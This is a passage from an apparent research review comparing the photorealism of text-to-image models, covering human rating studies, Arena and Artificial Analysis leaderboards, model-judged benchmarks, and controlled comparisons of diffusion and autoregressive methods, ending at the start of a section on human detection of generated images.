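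Using more raters per image also helps, though raters do not always agree. The researchers collected 60 ratings per image for 13 captions on which earlier raters had disagreed. When they drew only a few of those ratings at random, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than the photographs by chance, especially on alignment. For some images, the scores formed several peaks, and few raters gave a score near the average.

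Agreement was also lower on unusual prompts, possibly because raters struggle to judge how real a picture looks when the scene could not exist. Alpha for realism was 0.41 on COCO captions, 0.21 on PartiPrompts and 0.13 on DrawBench. On DrawBench, Stable Diffusion's lead over GLIDE (2.87 to 2.67) was not statistically significant.

### Twenty-six models on one scale

Lee and colleagues used a similar procedure in 2023 for their benchmark, HEIM. They recruited Masters on Mechanical Turk, collected at least five ratings per image, and asked whether each image was AI-generated or real. COCO photographs averaged 4.48 out of 5, and none of the 26 models scored above 3. DALL-E 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on photographs were among the best. Models fine-tuned on art tended to score lower.

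The photographs' average is almost identical to the 4.49 that Otani and colleagues found in their main study, which also used Masters. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 3.09 in that earlier study and no more than 3 in HEIM. These similar scores are encouraging for the idea of a standard procedure. Both studies also found a gap of well over a point between the best models and photographs.

The realism scale that Lee and colleagues used mostly measures what raters believe about an image's origin, which the picture's subject can influence as well as its rendering. The lowest answer was "AI-generated photo", and the next was "Probably an AI-generated photo, but photorealistic". A rater who thought a picture looked just like a photograph but suspected a computer had made it would therefore give it a 2, whereas "Probably a real photo, but with irregular textures and shapes" was worth a 4. This makes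 their conclusion that raters generally did not find any model's images photorealistic too strong.

A model's average score also doesn't measure how realistic its best images are. If 40% of its images scored 5 and 60% scored 1, the average would be 2.6, even though raters had taken two images in five for real photographs. It is safer to conclude that, in 2023, raters leaned towards calling the average image from every tested model AI-generated. Tests in which people sort images into real and generated measure more directly how many pass as photographs.

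HEIM also compared FID with human ratings of photorealism across many models and found a correlation of 0.59. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, FID accounts for about 35% of the variation in the ratings ($0.59^2 \approx 0.35$). The models ranged from small early systems to DALL-E 2, and such a wide range usually strengthens a correlation, so FID may be less informative when comparing models of similar quality. In the smaller study by Otani and colleagues, CogView2 had the best FID of the four models but came third on realism, while GLIDE had the worst FID and came second.

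### The missing three-way comparison

None of the papers on Imagen, Parti and Muse reports a human comparison between any two of these models. Raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, GLIDE and two other systems; Parti with XMC-GAN, retrieved images and a smaller version of Parti; and Muse with Stable Diffusion, but only on alignment with the prompt.

With a common opponent, an indirect comparison would be possible. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, gives each competitor a strength $s$ and assumes that

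$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Imagen's and Parti's preference rates against photographs cannot reasonably be used to estimate how often raters would prefer one model to the other, because the two tests used different sets of photographs and their percentages count different things. If both rates came from the same test, and photographs had a strength of 1, Imagen's rate of 39.5% would give it a strength of 0.395/0.605 ≈ 0.65, and Parti's 45.2% would give it 0.452/0.548 ≈ 0.82. Raters would then prefer Parti to Imagen in 0.82/(0.82 + 0.65) ≈ 56% of comparisons. Muse has no realism result to use in this calculation.

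The two larger studies of 2023 did not fill the gap. Lee and colleagues tested models that outside researchers could access, which left out Imagen and Parti because Google had not released either with its paper. Otani and colleagues tested none of the three systems. The closest substitute in HEIM, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, is DeepFloyd-IF, an open model with a design much like Imagen's. In HEIM's summary of image quality, the largest version of DeepFloyd-IF outscored 56% of the other models, while DALL-E 2 outscored every other model. Raters in the Imagen study had preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2, so DeepFloyd-IF is probably a poor stand-in for it.

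## How current systems rank on realism

OpenAI's image models lead the main public rankings of late 2026, ahead of models from Microsoft, xAI and Google. These rankings are based on which images people prefer. Other tests have an AI model score images against a checklist. Both methods show fairly well which models are strongest overall, but they mix realism with other qualities, so they are weaker evidence of which models' images look most like photographs.

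### How votes become ratings

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and compare the responses of two unnamed models. According to Arena's *How It Works*, users vote for the response they prefer and learn the models' names only afterwards. Each model is compared with many others, so models on Arena have opponents in common, which Imagen, Parti and Muse never did.

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. A rating $R$ is a competitor's strength $s$ on a logarithmic scale, $400 \log_{10} s$ plus a constant, where the 400 is a convention from chess. The probability that model A beats model B then depends only on the gap between their ratings:

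$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 1266 should win about 65% of comparisons with a model rated 1160, because $1/(1 + 10^{-106/400}) \approx 0.65$.

To find the ratings, a computer looks for the values that make the recorded votes least surprising. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* gives the penalty for a single vote as

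$$-y \log p - (1-y) \log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a win and $y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the ratings gave a model a 90% chance, a win adds 0.11 to the total penalty and a loss adds 2.30. The best ratings are those with the lowest total.

Ratings can predict which of two models would win even if the two have rarely been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with the same other models. This matters because a list of 54 models contains 1,431 pairs. The prediction can fail if, for example, the lower-rated model is good at the subjects where the other is weak, since a single rating doesn't show how a model performs on each subject.

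Like any preference rate, a rating gap shows how often one model beats another, but not by how much. Ratings also don't measure how close a model's images come to real photographs, because the comparisons include no photographs. If every model improved equally, the gaps between their ratings would stay the same.

### Arena's photorealistic category

Arena introduced separate rankings for seven categories of prompt in February 2026. The most common category, "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery", made up about 43% of the user prompts Arena analyzed. On April 9, Arena (2026) ranked 54 models in this category using 2,086,258 votes.

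| Place | Company | Probable model | Rating | Leader's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Nano Banana 2 | 1266 ± 8 | |
| 2 | Google | Nano Banana Pro | 1248 ± 6 | 53% |
| 3 | OpenAI | GPT-Image-1.5 | 1245 ± 6 | 53% |
| 4 | Google | Nano Banana Pro | 1243 ± 6 | 53% |
| 5 | Microsoft | MAI-Image-2 | 1211 ± 8 | 58% |
| 6 | xAI | Grok Imagine | 1182 ± 5 | 62% |
| 11 | Black Forest Labs | A FLUX model | 1160 ± 5 | 65% |

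The ranking listed only companies, so the model names are inferences, mostly from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). For example, Google had seven entries in February and eight in April. The only Google image model Arena recorded adding in between was Nano Banana 2, in a version with web search. Nano Banana Pro probably appears twice because Arena lists a standard and a higher-resolution version.

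The leader was ahead by more than the margin of error, but it would still lose 47 of 100 comparisons with the second-place model. The next three models were too close to separate. Even the last of the 54 models, rated 923, should beat the leader about 12% of the time.

The order also changes quickly. On February 9, 2026, Arena ranked an OpenAI model first with a score of 1254, statistically tied with two Google models at 1248 and 1245. The April ranking was out of date within two weeks, when Arena added OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

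### What the voters judge

Arena's category rankings use the same votes as its main ranking, filtered by type of prompt. A vote in the photorealistic category means that someone preferred an image made from a photographic prompt, and Arena does not ask voters which image looks more real.

One of Arena's sample prompts for the category asks for a misty morning in a Danish village, with a black cat in mid-stride, a bicycle with chipped blue paint, rye bread in its basket, a cracked windowpane and a flock of starlings. A voter could reasonably choose an image that includes the starlings over one that looks more like a photograph but leaves them out. The prompt also asks for an "award-winning" style, so a voter could also choose the more beautiful image. The rating therefore combines photorealism with image-text alignment and appeal, and Arena does not publish separate figures for each.

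Realism probably counted for more when many models produced obviously artificial skin or melted hands. The best models of 2026 make such errors less often, so the other two qualities may decide more of the votes. The "cinematic" half of the category adds to the problem because film lighting and color grading are meant to make a scene look more striking than it would in a snapshot.

Arena uses a language model to filter out about 15% of prompts, such as requests for a résumé or a video, which give voters little basis for comparing two images. When Arena recalculated the ratings without them, strong models rose and weak ones fell, because votes on those prompts, like votes from careless raters, had narrowed the gaps between models.

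### The leaders of late 2026

All the leading models of late 2026 came out after the April ranking, so the best evidence on them comes from rankings of qualities broader than realism or different from it. On November 29, 2026, Arena ranked 88 models on prompts for art. The *Text to Image Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks 165 models on overall preference and includes releases up to September 2026.

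| Model | Company | Arena, art prompts | Artificial Analysis, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1st (1422) | 1st (1195) |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst | OpenAI | 2nd (1418) | Not listed |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | OpenAI | 3rd (1391) | 2nd (1189) |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | Microsoft | 4th (1376) | Not listed |
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 5th (1375) | 3rd (1171) |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 7th (1333) | 5th (1148) |
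| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | xAI | 8th (1331) | 4th (1153) |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Google | 13th (1274) | Not listed |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 23rd | 11th (1100) |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | Google | 51st | 44th (997) |
| Imagen 3 | Google | 72nd | 89th (915) |

The two sets of ratings have different zero points, so scores can only be compared within a column. The sites also run some models at different quality settings.

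The art ranking is an imperfect guide to photographs. In January 2026, FLUX.2 [dev] did well on art but poorly on portraits compared with similar models, while Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall and 6th on portraits. Overall rankings are more informative, at least on Arena, because a large share of the prompts are photographic. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI also held the first three places in Arena's overall ranking on September 9, so it probably leads on photographic prompts as well, though its margin could be quite different.

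The rankings of new entries need particular caution. On that date, Sunburst had 3,149 votes and Flare 2,856, against 78,731 for GPT-Image-2, and Arena could not yet determine which of the two new models was better. Companies also tend to announce a ranking when it is most flattering. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* dates from August, and by September 9 the model was fourth. Microsoft AI's report that the model improved on its predecessor in every Arena category is more useful, because those categories include photorealism.

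Over a longer period, the progress is clear. DALL-E 2, which led the image quality summary in the 2023 HEIM benchmark, ranks 163rd of the 165 models on Artificial Analysis' list, with a rating of 542. If that list uses the usual 400-point scale, the current leader should beat DALL-E 2 in about 98% of comparisons.

OpenAI says its Images 2.5 system allows "heightened realism" compared with Images 2.0, in a safety document that warns of more convincing deepfakes. This is plausible, but OpenAI is describing its own product. A direct test would compare each model's images with real photographs, as Imagen's developers did. *RealGen* came close to this in 2025, but it predates all of the top eight models in Arena's art ranking.

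### Benchmarks with a model as the judge

Votes are slow to collect and do not record why an image lost. Many recent benchmarks instead use a vision-language model as the judge, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers give every image generator the same prompts, then show the judge each picture with its prompt and a list of things to check.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 1,000 prompts, half of them short and half long, each in Chinese and English. Its judge checks up to 56 details in each image and gives each detail a fail, a pass or an "excel", worth 0, 60 or 100 points. These points are averaged to give a score for each of five areas and an overall score. To train the judge, 80 art-school graduates scored more than 130,000 images without knowing which model had made them. At least three people reviewed each image.

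| Model | Quality | Real-world fidelity | Creative generation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 58.65 | 57.38 | 75.23 | 64.69 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 54.77 | 54.28 | 67.05 | 59.82 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 55.14 | 53.95 | 66.35 | 59.65 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 55.67 | 54.07 | 66.23 | 59.45 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 54.39 | 51.83 | 64.94 | 57.84 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 50.90 | 45.59 | 51.14 | 51.99 |

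These results are for the Chinese prompts, and the results for the English prompts are similar. "Real-world fidelity" here means factual, cultural and physical accuracy rather than photorealism, so a cartoon of the right building could score well and a photorealistic image of a building that does not exist could score badly.

Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen image models, and the judge is a Qwen model too, but the ranking shows little sign of favoritism. The first four models are in the same order on Artificial Analysis' list, which is based on people's votes. The judge's ranking of the 18 models also correlated with that of human experts at 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones, where 1 would mean the same order. But a judge can rank models well on average and still be wrong about many individual images, and the 18 models differ enough in quality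 to make ranking them fairly easy.

The overall score reflects much more than how a picture looks. The detail that separated the models most was correct spelling, and GPT Image 2 scored above 90 on graphic design and game design. A model could gain several places by improving its lettering without making its photographs more realistic.

### Saturation and drift

Li and colleagues found that the variance between models was more than 11 times as large for creative generation as for quality. They conclude that every serious model now has good basic image quality. The quality scores suggest a less favorable conclusion. All 18 models fell within a narrow range, from 48 to 59, which is below the 60 given for a pass and not close to the maximum.

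Scores on older and simpler benchmarks have come close to the maximum. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that strong models now score almost the same on popular tests of prompt-following, and that on some tests the scores have come to agree less with human judgment as generators improved.

An unchanged judge can become less reliable as generators improve. Suppose it wrongly fails 5% of correct images and wrongly passes 5% of incorrect ones. If a generator is right half the time, the judge wrongly fails 2.5% of all its images and rightly fails 47.5%, so 95% of the recorded failures are real. If a generator is right 99% of the time, the judge wrongly fails 4.95% of its images and rightly fails only 0.95%. The judge's mistakes then make up 84% of the recorded failures, and a developer who trained a model to avoid those failures would mostly be fitting it to the judge's errors.

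The judge's mistakes are also systematic. Li and colleagues criticize the UniGenBench++ benchmark for using Google's Gemini 2.5 both as its judge and as the source of labels for training another judge, which then inherits Gemini's biases. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 4,000-prompt benchmark from Tencent, adds that vision-language models often accept misspelled text in an image because they recognize it as the expected word. It also criticizes judges that give only a single score, which can miss a local defect such as a deformed object.

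A judge that misses a misspelled sign may well miss a sixth finger, and small errors like these often reveal that an image is generated. Liang and colleagues address this by having their judge explain its scores and by using a separate text recognition program for lettering. But they score only alignment, aesthetics and text, and don't measure realism separately.

### Plausible images with physical errors

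Models score lowest in Qwen-Image-Bench on details that matter to anyone looking closely at a photograph. A fail is worth 0 and a pass 60, so we can calculate the minimum share of images that failed from each average. If the best model averages 20.9 on anatomy, at most 20.9/60, or 35%, of its images passed and at least 65% failed. The share of failures would be even higher if any images scored "excel".

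| Detail | Best score of any model | Minimum share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 20.9 | 65% |
| Physical logic | 31.9 | 47% |
| Objects | 41.9 | 30% |
| Animals | 42.6 | 29% |
| Contact between things | 43.3 | 28% |

The judge is supposed to record a failure only when a clear defect noticeably reduces the image's quality. If it does this reliably, then even the strongest of the 18 models often made visible mistakes in bodies and physics, although voters at the time already preferred its images to almost all others. Voters may have missed these mistakes, or may have seen similar ones in both images.

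The figures do not translate directly into a rate of unrealistic photographs. The prompts include illustrations and game art, where odd anatomy may be stylistic. Li and colleagues also checked the judge against experts on the five broad areas, not on each detail. The test predates GPT-Image-2.5.

### Google's later models

Arena, Artificial Analysis and Alibaba have all compared later versions of Imagen with rival models, but none measured realism separately. Arena's photorealistic category comes closest. The three Google models near the top of the April ranking were almost certainly Nano Banana models, which belong to the Gemini family, and Google's next-highest model was rated 1163. Imagen models therefore probably scored no higher than 1163, so the leader should have beaten the best Imagen model at least 64% of the time.

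Imagen 4 Ultra came 13th of 18 in Qwen-Image-Bench. It was 24 points behind GPT Image 2 on creative generation but only 8 behind on quality, so its low overall rank probably exaggerates how much worse its pictures look. It was also closer to the Nano Banana models on quality than in any other area in the table above.

Parti and Google's Muse appear in none of these rankings. The Muse Image model in seventh place on Artificial Analysis' list comes from Meta.

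## Whether diffusion or autoregression gives more realistic images

Experiments that hold model size or compute equal do not show that either diffusion or autoregression produces more realistic images. The tokenizer, text encoder, training data and later tuning also affect the result, and in the best recent experiment, changing the tokenizer affected the scores more than changing the method. Most of these experiments measure alignment or FID rather than how realistic people find the images. Many recent systems also combine the two methods, which makes it even harder to attribute realism to either one.

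### The case for each method

A diffusion model refines the whole picture at every step, so it can correct early mistakes. An autoregressive model cannot revise a token once it has generated it, and its mistakes add up. *Text-to-image Diffusion Models in Generative AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the method's main weaknesses. If each of Parti's 1,024 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of a visible error, then $1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%$ of images would contain at least one.

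Diffusion models can also work on pixels or continuous codes, so they don't have to round values to a fixed list of tokens. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) notes that discrete tokens are compact and have clear probabilities, but that the rounding can leave artifacts in the image.

The argument for autoregression is that it treats an image like text, so the same kind of network can handle both, improve with size as language models do, and use what it has learned from text about how things look and fit together. Zhang and Tang (2024), in *Text-to-Image Synthesis*, a survey since extended to cover work up to 2026, see this shared format as autoregression's main advantage.

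Neither method has these advantages to itself, however. Imagen is a diffusion model, but it takes its knowledge of language from T5-XXL, a language model. Diffusion models also improve predictably with size. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Know, then Draw*, trained families of autoregressive and diffusion models and fitted a formula of the same form to both:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

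Here $L$ is the training loss, $N$ is the number of trained parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training data. The constants $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the methods, and $E$ is the level that the loss approaches as the model and the data grow. Autoregressive models can produce continuous codes instead of choosing codes from a list.

### The verdict of 2023

Zhang and colleagues concluded in their survey that diffusion models beat autoregressive ones on image quality. Their evidence was a table of FID scores on COCO, in which seven diffusion models scored between 6.75 and 12.63, and three models listed as autoregressive scored between 17.89 and 27.10.

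The table leaves out Parti, although the survey discusses Parti's set of test prompts. Parti's FID score of 7.23 would have placed it third of eleven, just ahead of Imagen and 0.48 points behind the best diffusion model. Make-A-Scene, another autoregressive model, scored 11.84 without training on COCO, which is better than two of the diffusion models. Of the three models listed as autoregressive, LAFITE is a GAN, and DALL-E and CogView date from 2021, before most of the diffusion models in the table. The scores mainly show that newer models beat older ones, and FID is a poor guide to realism.

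Other results from 2023 give the verdict somewhat better support. In the HEIM benchmark, open autoregressive models needed more parameters than diffusion models for comparable results, but those models were small and their developers had trained them differently. In the study by Stein and colleagues, diffusion models fooled people most often on three of four image collections, but the models differed in much more than method. The developers of DALL-E 2 made a fairer comparison by trying both methods for the part of their system that turns a text embedding into an image embedding. Diffusion worked better, but that part produces no pixels, so the result is weak evidence about realism.

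Zhang and Tang still consider diffusion the leading method for quality on open-ended prompts. They avoid ranking models by scores from different papers, because the scores depend on data, resolution and test procedure. Their judgment may be right, but diffusion's lead could partly reflect the greater effort it has received, since most developers have chosen it.

### Comparisons at equal compute or size

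Tables that sort scores by method have the same problem today. *DPAR* (2025), which introduces an autoregressive model, lists FID scores on ImageNet of 2.06 for a diffusion model with 675 million parameters and 4.02 for a masked token model with 227 million. *DPAR* compares its own model mainly with LlamaGen, because differences in tokenizer, token order and training would make most other comparisons unfair.

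The most complete controlled comparison is *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (Kilian, Jampani and Zettlemoyer, May 2024). It compares diffusion, autoregressive and masked token models trained on the same captioned web images at 256×256 pixels. All the models use similar transformers and the same text embeddings, and each type comes in four sizes, up to about 3.1 billion parameters. The paper plots FID and CLIP score against training compute. It calculates FID with CLIP embeddings, so its FID scores are not comparable with the usual ones.

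With little computation, autoregressive models had the best FID, but the trend suggested that diffusion models would eventually catch up. Autoregressive and masked token models both had clearly better CLIP scores than diffusion models, so their images matched the prompts better.

In a further test with medium-sized models, diffusion was already ahead on FID, with 69.3 against 75.7 for autoregression. A gap of this size may mean little, because the autoregressive model's FID varied almost as much, from 75.7 to 82.0, when the researchers changed only the learning-rate schedule and whether they averaged the model's weights over time.

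The comparison also deliberately removes one of diffusion's supposed advantages, a more accurate autoencoder. Latent diffusion models rely on an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. A tokenizer is an autoencoder that uses a fixed list of codes. Researchers often measure how much is lost in compression by rFID, the FID between original images and their restored versions. Kilian and colleagues had a continuous autoencoder with an rFID of 1.06, but they gave the diffusion models one with 2.41, close to the tokenizer's 2.78. This was the right choice for isolating the effect of the method. A developer who wants the best pictures would probably choose the better autoencoder, although the researchers found that diffusion models need more size and computation to benefit from it.

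Kilian and colleagues copied most of their settings from earlier work and studied only initial training at low resolution, without the later tuning that commercial models receive.

### Autoregression before diffusion

In October 2026, Mao and colleagues reported a comparison of smaller models, each with about 400 million parameters and trained on the same number of images. They trained some by diffusion alone, on either pixels or compressed images, and others in two stages. For the best two-stage model, they first trained an autoregressive model to predict image tokens from the prompt, then froze it and added diffusion layers that turn the tokens into pixels.

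They tested the models on GenEval and DPG-Bench, which measure how well images match their prompts. Higher is better.

| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel diffusion | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| Latent diffusion | 57.3 | 64.3 |
| Latent diffusion, then pixel diffusion | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| Autoregression, then pixel diffusion | 65.5 | 71.1 |
| The same, with a different tokenizer | 54.7 | 63.0 |

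Autoregression followed by diffusion did best on both tests. Two stages of diffusion did poorly, which shows that splitting the training into stages is not enough. But the advantage of starting with autoregression depends on the tokenizer. In the last row, the researchers replaced their own tokenizer with the one from Emu3.5, an existing image model. The GenEval score of the model that used autoregression followed by diffusion fell by 10.8 points, more than its 4.3-point lead over pixel diffusion, so it ended up behind.

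The autoregressive stage can also produce images without the diffusion layers if the tokenizer has a decoder. With the Emu3.5 tokenizer, it scored 57.5 on GenEval and 65.9 on DPG-Bench, about the same as latent diffusion, although the autoregressive stage has only 250 million parameters. This is the closest the experiment comes to a direct comparison of the two methods.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The best model's tokens came from Qwen2.5-VL, which learned from both text and images, while the two-stage diffusion model used an autoencoder built on DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Some of the best model's advantage on tests of prompt-following may therefore come from Qwen2.5-VL rather than from autoregression.

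Mao and colleagues also estimated the lowest loss the diffusion layers could reach with unlimited size and data, at 0.070 after autoregressive training and 0.079 for pixel diffusion from scratch. During training, however, the added diffusion layers receive tokens taken from the image they have to restore, which makes their task easier. The lower loss may therefore not mean more realistic pictures when the tokens come from a prompt.

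### What the tokenizer contributes

The Emu3.5 tokenizer did worse in this experiment, although it reconstructed images much more accurately. Its rFID was 1.04, against 40.5 for the researchers' own tokenizer, which keeps an image's content but loses much of its appearance. Another version had no image decoder, so it could not reconstruct images, yet it led to scores of 64.8 and 67.7. When diffusion generates the pixels, the tokens apparently need to record an image's content more than its appearance.

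Accuracy may still matter for realism, particularly texture, even where it does not affect alignment with the prompt. GenEval and DPG-Bench check objects, colors and positions, so they would hardly register smeared skin or fabric. When Kilian and colleagues trained the same diffusion model with different autoencoders, the more accurate ones consistently gave better FID but made little difference to CLIP score after long training.

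It is also doubtful that a fixed list of codes has to lose more detail. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling*, compared tokenizers and continuous autoencoders by the number of bits they use. For a picture divided into $h \times w$ patches, a tokenizer with $C$ codes and an autoencoder with $D$ numbers per patch use

$$B_{\text{discrete}} = h\,w\,\lceil \log_2 C \rceil \qquad\text{and}\qquad B_{\text{continuous}} = 16\,h\,w\,D$$

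bits, if each number takes 16 bits. Parti's tokenizer uses 13,312 bits for a 256×256 picture. A continuous autoencoder with the same patches and four numbers for each uses 65,536, almost five times as many. Comparisons between the two kinds have therefore often been comparisons between strong and weak compression.

With 65,536 bits, the researchers' tokenizer had an rFID of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's continuous autoencoder (lower is better). With a quarter of the bits, its rFID was still only 0.50. Its newer components, including a pretrained image encoder, may explain part of the improvement, but older tokenizers seem to lose detail largely because they use too few bits.

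More bits make the tokens harder to predict. Spreading 65,536 bits over 256 tokens allows $2^{256}$ codes for each token, far too many for a network to give each one a probability. In tests by Yu, Liu and colleagues, the usual method became impractical beyond $2^{18}$, or 262,144 codes. They instead have the network fill in the bits of each token a few at a time. Their best model has an FID of 0.99 on ImageNet, ahead of leading diffusion models. Discrete tokens can therefore compete on this benchmark, but the result doesn't show that the pictures look more real, since real validation photographs score worse, at 1.68.

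The visual encoder also affects results when the generation method stays the same. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept the diffusion method and changed only how the model represents images. SigLIP 2, an encoder that learned from captioned images, gave better results on GenEval and DPG-Bench than the autoencoder from FLUX.1. Training directly on pixels also did worse than SigLIP 2. Every version used the same guidance weight, so some might have done better with a different one.

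The kind of token can reverse a ranking of methods. *Hyperspherical Latents Improve Continuous-Token Autoregressive Generation* (2025) cites a study of models with 166 million to 3.1 billion parameters. Autoregression had a better FID than masked generation at every size when the tokens came from a fixed list, but masked generation did better with continuous tokens. The suggested reason is that a continuous token can be slightly too large or too small, and this error grows as an autoregressive model builds on its own output. The paper's remedy is to give all token vectors the same length.

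### Text encoders, data and tuning

Kilian and colleagues gave every model the same text embeddings, but commercial systems also differ in the embeddings they use. Imagen's developers had found that a larger text encoder helped more than a larger image network. According to Zhang and Tang, later studies complicate this finding. Results depend on how a system extracts embeddings from a language model, researchers have switched to smaller encoders with little loss in performance, and image networks often don't use all the information in the embeddings. A stronger encoder should mainly improve alignment with the prompt, although raters may also find the images more realistic.

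Training data also affects results. Tong and colleagues compared web images with their original captions, web images with captions written by a model, and pictures from the stock photo company Shutterstock, and found that each source had different strengths. They got the best results by using web images to teach the model to describe pictures and Shutterstock's to teach it to generate them. Zhang and Tang warn that larger datasets, better autoencoders and better captions account for part of the progress that people attribute to diffusion transformers, the networks that have largely replaced earlier designs in diffusion models.

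Developers often train image models further on pairs of images, one of which people preferred. *ToPO* (2026) compares two ways of doing this, ToPO and Diffusion-DPO, using the same starting model, the same order of preference data and 500 updates for each. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO did better on all five automatic scores. On Stable Diffusion XL, it did better on three, while Diffusion-DPO scored higher on PickScore, which predicts people's preferences, and on a measure of aesthetics. The choice of tuning method can therefore change the scores even when the generation method stays the same. A comparison between a tuned diffusion model and an untuned autoregressive model would mix the effect of tuning with the effect of the generation method.

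### Systems that combine the methods

Mao and colleagues built a system in which autoregression produces a rough description of the picture in tokens and diffusion draws the picture from it. Scaling the system up to about 3 billion parameters took roughly 6,600 hours of computation on Nvidia's H100 chips. The larger model scored 86 on GenEval and 87.8 on DPG-Bench, close to the 87 and 88.3 of Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters. They rewrote the test prompts to suit the model and selected among fixed random seeds, so the comparison is only approximate.

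Other models use diffusion inside each autoregressive step. *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) describes one that generates a picture patch by patch, as Parti does, but represents each patch by a list of continuous numbers instead of a code from a fixed list. A transformer summarizes the earlier patches, and a small diffusion network starts from noise and uses the summary to produce the next patch. The model still cannot go back to correct a patch. *MixAR* (2025) first generates discrete tokens and then uses them to guide continuous ones, which carry more detail.

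A single network can also use autoregression for text and diffusion for images. Tong and colleagues trained models of this kind, as did the researchers behind *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). For images, both use flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion training described for Imagen. The model of Tong and colleagues sees a mixture of a compressed image $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$,

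$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0$$

and learns to predict $z_0 - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the image. It refines all parts of the image together, while the text tokens follow one another as in any language model. This weakens the argument that only autoregression lets images and text share a network. Adding images also had little effect on how well the model predicted text.

In systems that combine the two methods, it is unclear what it would mean for one to give more realistic images than the other. In Mao and colleagues' model, for example, convincing skin is probably due mostly to diffusion, since it draws the pixels, but either stage could be responsible for a hand having the right number of fingers.

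### Masked tokens after Muse

Masked generation continued after Muse, often under the name "discrete diffusion". Hiding more and more of an image's tokens resembles adding noise, and filling them in resembles removing it. *SNCE* (2026) describes Emu3.5 as a large model of this type, with 30 billion parameters and a list of 131,072 codes, 16 times as many as Muse had.

In a controlled comparison of small models, using their best way of supplying the text, Kilian and colleagues measured a worse FID for masked generation from a fixed list of codes (97.0) than for autoregression (83.1). The masked models kept Muse's speed advantage, since the number of steps had little effect on image quality. The better results with continuous tokens suggest that Muse's list of codes may have limited its image quality more than its order of generation did.

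Other systems still use this idea in part. The model by Yu, Liu and colleagues generates tokens one after another, as Parti does, but fills in the hidden bits within each token much as Muse fills in an image's hidden tokens.

### What the current rankings can show

Developers were still building large models with both diffusion and autoregression in 2025 and 2026. Qwen-Image uses a flow objective and takes its text embeddings from a vision-language model, according to Zhang and Tang. *BitDance* (2026), a paper on an autoregressive model with binary tokens, cites the developers' descriptions of three other models: Z-Image is a diffusion transformer, GLM-Image is autoregressive, and NextStep-1 is autoregressive with continuous tokens. Methods can change between versions, so the design of Qwen-Image does not establish how Qwen Image 2.0 Pro works.

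The designs of Qwen-Image, Z-Image, GLM-Image, NextStep-1 and Emu3.5 do not explain which models lead the rankings, because none of the five is among the leaders. All are Chinese, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was the highest-placed Chinese model in Arena's image ranking for the week ending November 29, 2026, at 11th (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). The success of the ten models above it is evidence for diffusion or autoregression only if we know how each of them works, and even then their data and tuning could also explain it.

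### How much to credit to the method

The choice between diffusion and autoregression probably has some effect on realism, but the evidence does not show how large the effect is, or even clearly which method is better. Imagen, a diffusion model, and Parti, an autoregressive one, had almost the same FID in 2022, and the trends that Kilian and colleagues found for the two methods appeared to converge as training increased. The strongest technical objection to autoregression is that its codes lose detail, but this applies much less to tokenizers with more bits. The remaining argument for diffusion is that it can revise the whole picture, but none of these experiments isolates the benefit of doing so.

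A better test would combine each method with several tokenizers, keep the text encoder, data and tuning the same, and ask people to compare the results with photographs of the same scenes. Kilian et al. and Mao et al. each ran part of this test, but they relied on automatic scores. Until someone runs the full test with human raters, a photorealistic image is evidence that the whole system works well, but only weak evidence for the method the system uses.

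## Whether people can tell generated images from photographs

People usually do better than chance at telling generated images from photographs. In the main experiments with models from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%. Much of that variation probably comes from how the experimenters chose the images.

### What indistinguishable means

Generated images are indistinguishable from photographs to people if viewers sorting a mixture of the two do no better than chance. Any such claim has to specify the images, the viewers and the viewing time, because changing any of these can change the result. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, participants recognized 72% of the generated images when they saw each one for a second and 82% when they had 20 seconds.

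An average can also hide differences between viewers. Among participants who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right. If everyone had guessed, only about 1% would have scored that high.

### Sensitivity and response bias

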